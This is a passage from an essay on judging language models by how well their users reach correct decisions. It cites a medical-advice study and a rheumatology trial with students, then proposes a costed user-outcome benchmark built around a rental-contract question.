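Conventional tests would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions from MedQA about the same medical conditions. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't work either. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results across scenarios had no clear relationship to real people's.

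The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. The participants only imagined their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe theirs more fully or panic. With 600 responses per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points in the choice of action, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Medical students probably know which symptoms to mention and can reject an implausible suggestion. An outcome measure therefore shows how well a particular group of users does with a model, and a result for students may not apply to patients.

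A benchmark could include such a test for some of its prompts. For the rental contract, researchers would give participants the contract, assign them at random to different models or to no model, and ask for the last day they can give notice. A model would score well only if people found the right date. An answer that put the date in its fourth paragraph would lose points if readers missed it, and a friendly tone would help only if it made people read more carefully.

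The testers would need about 1,470 responses per model to distinguish a model that leads 60% of people to the right date from one that leads 65% there. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for up to two scenarios. At that rate, the responses would cost about £1,650 per model, far less than having experts mark 7,400 claims. Only the people who write the scenarios and settle the right answers need expertise, and the testers can reuse their work for every new model. The method is limited to questions where somebody can establish the right decision in advance, such as when to give notice or whether to call an ambulance, so it couldn't cover whether the tenant ought to move out at all.
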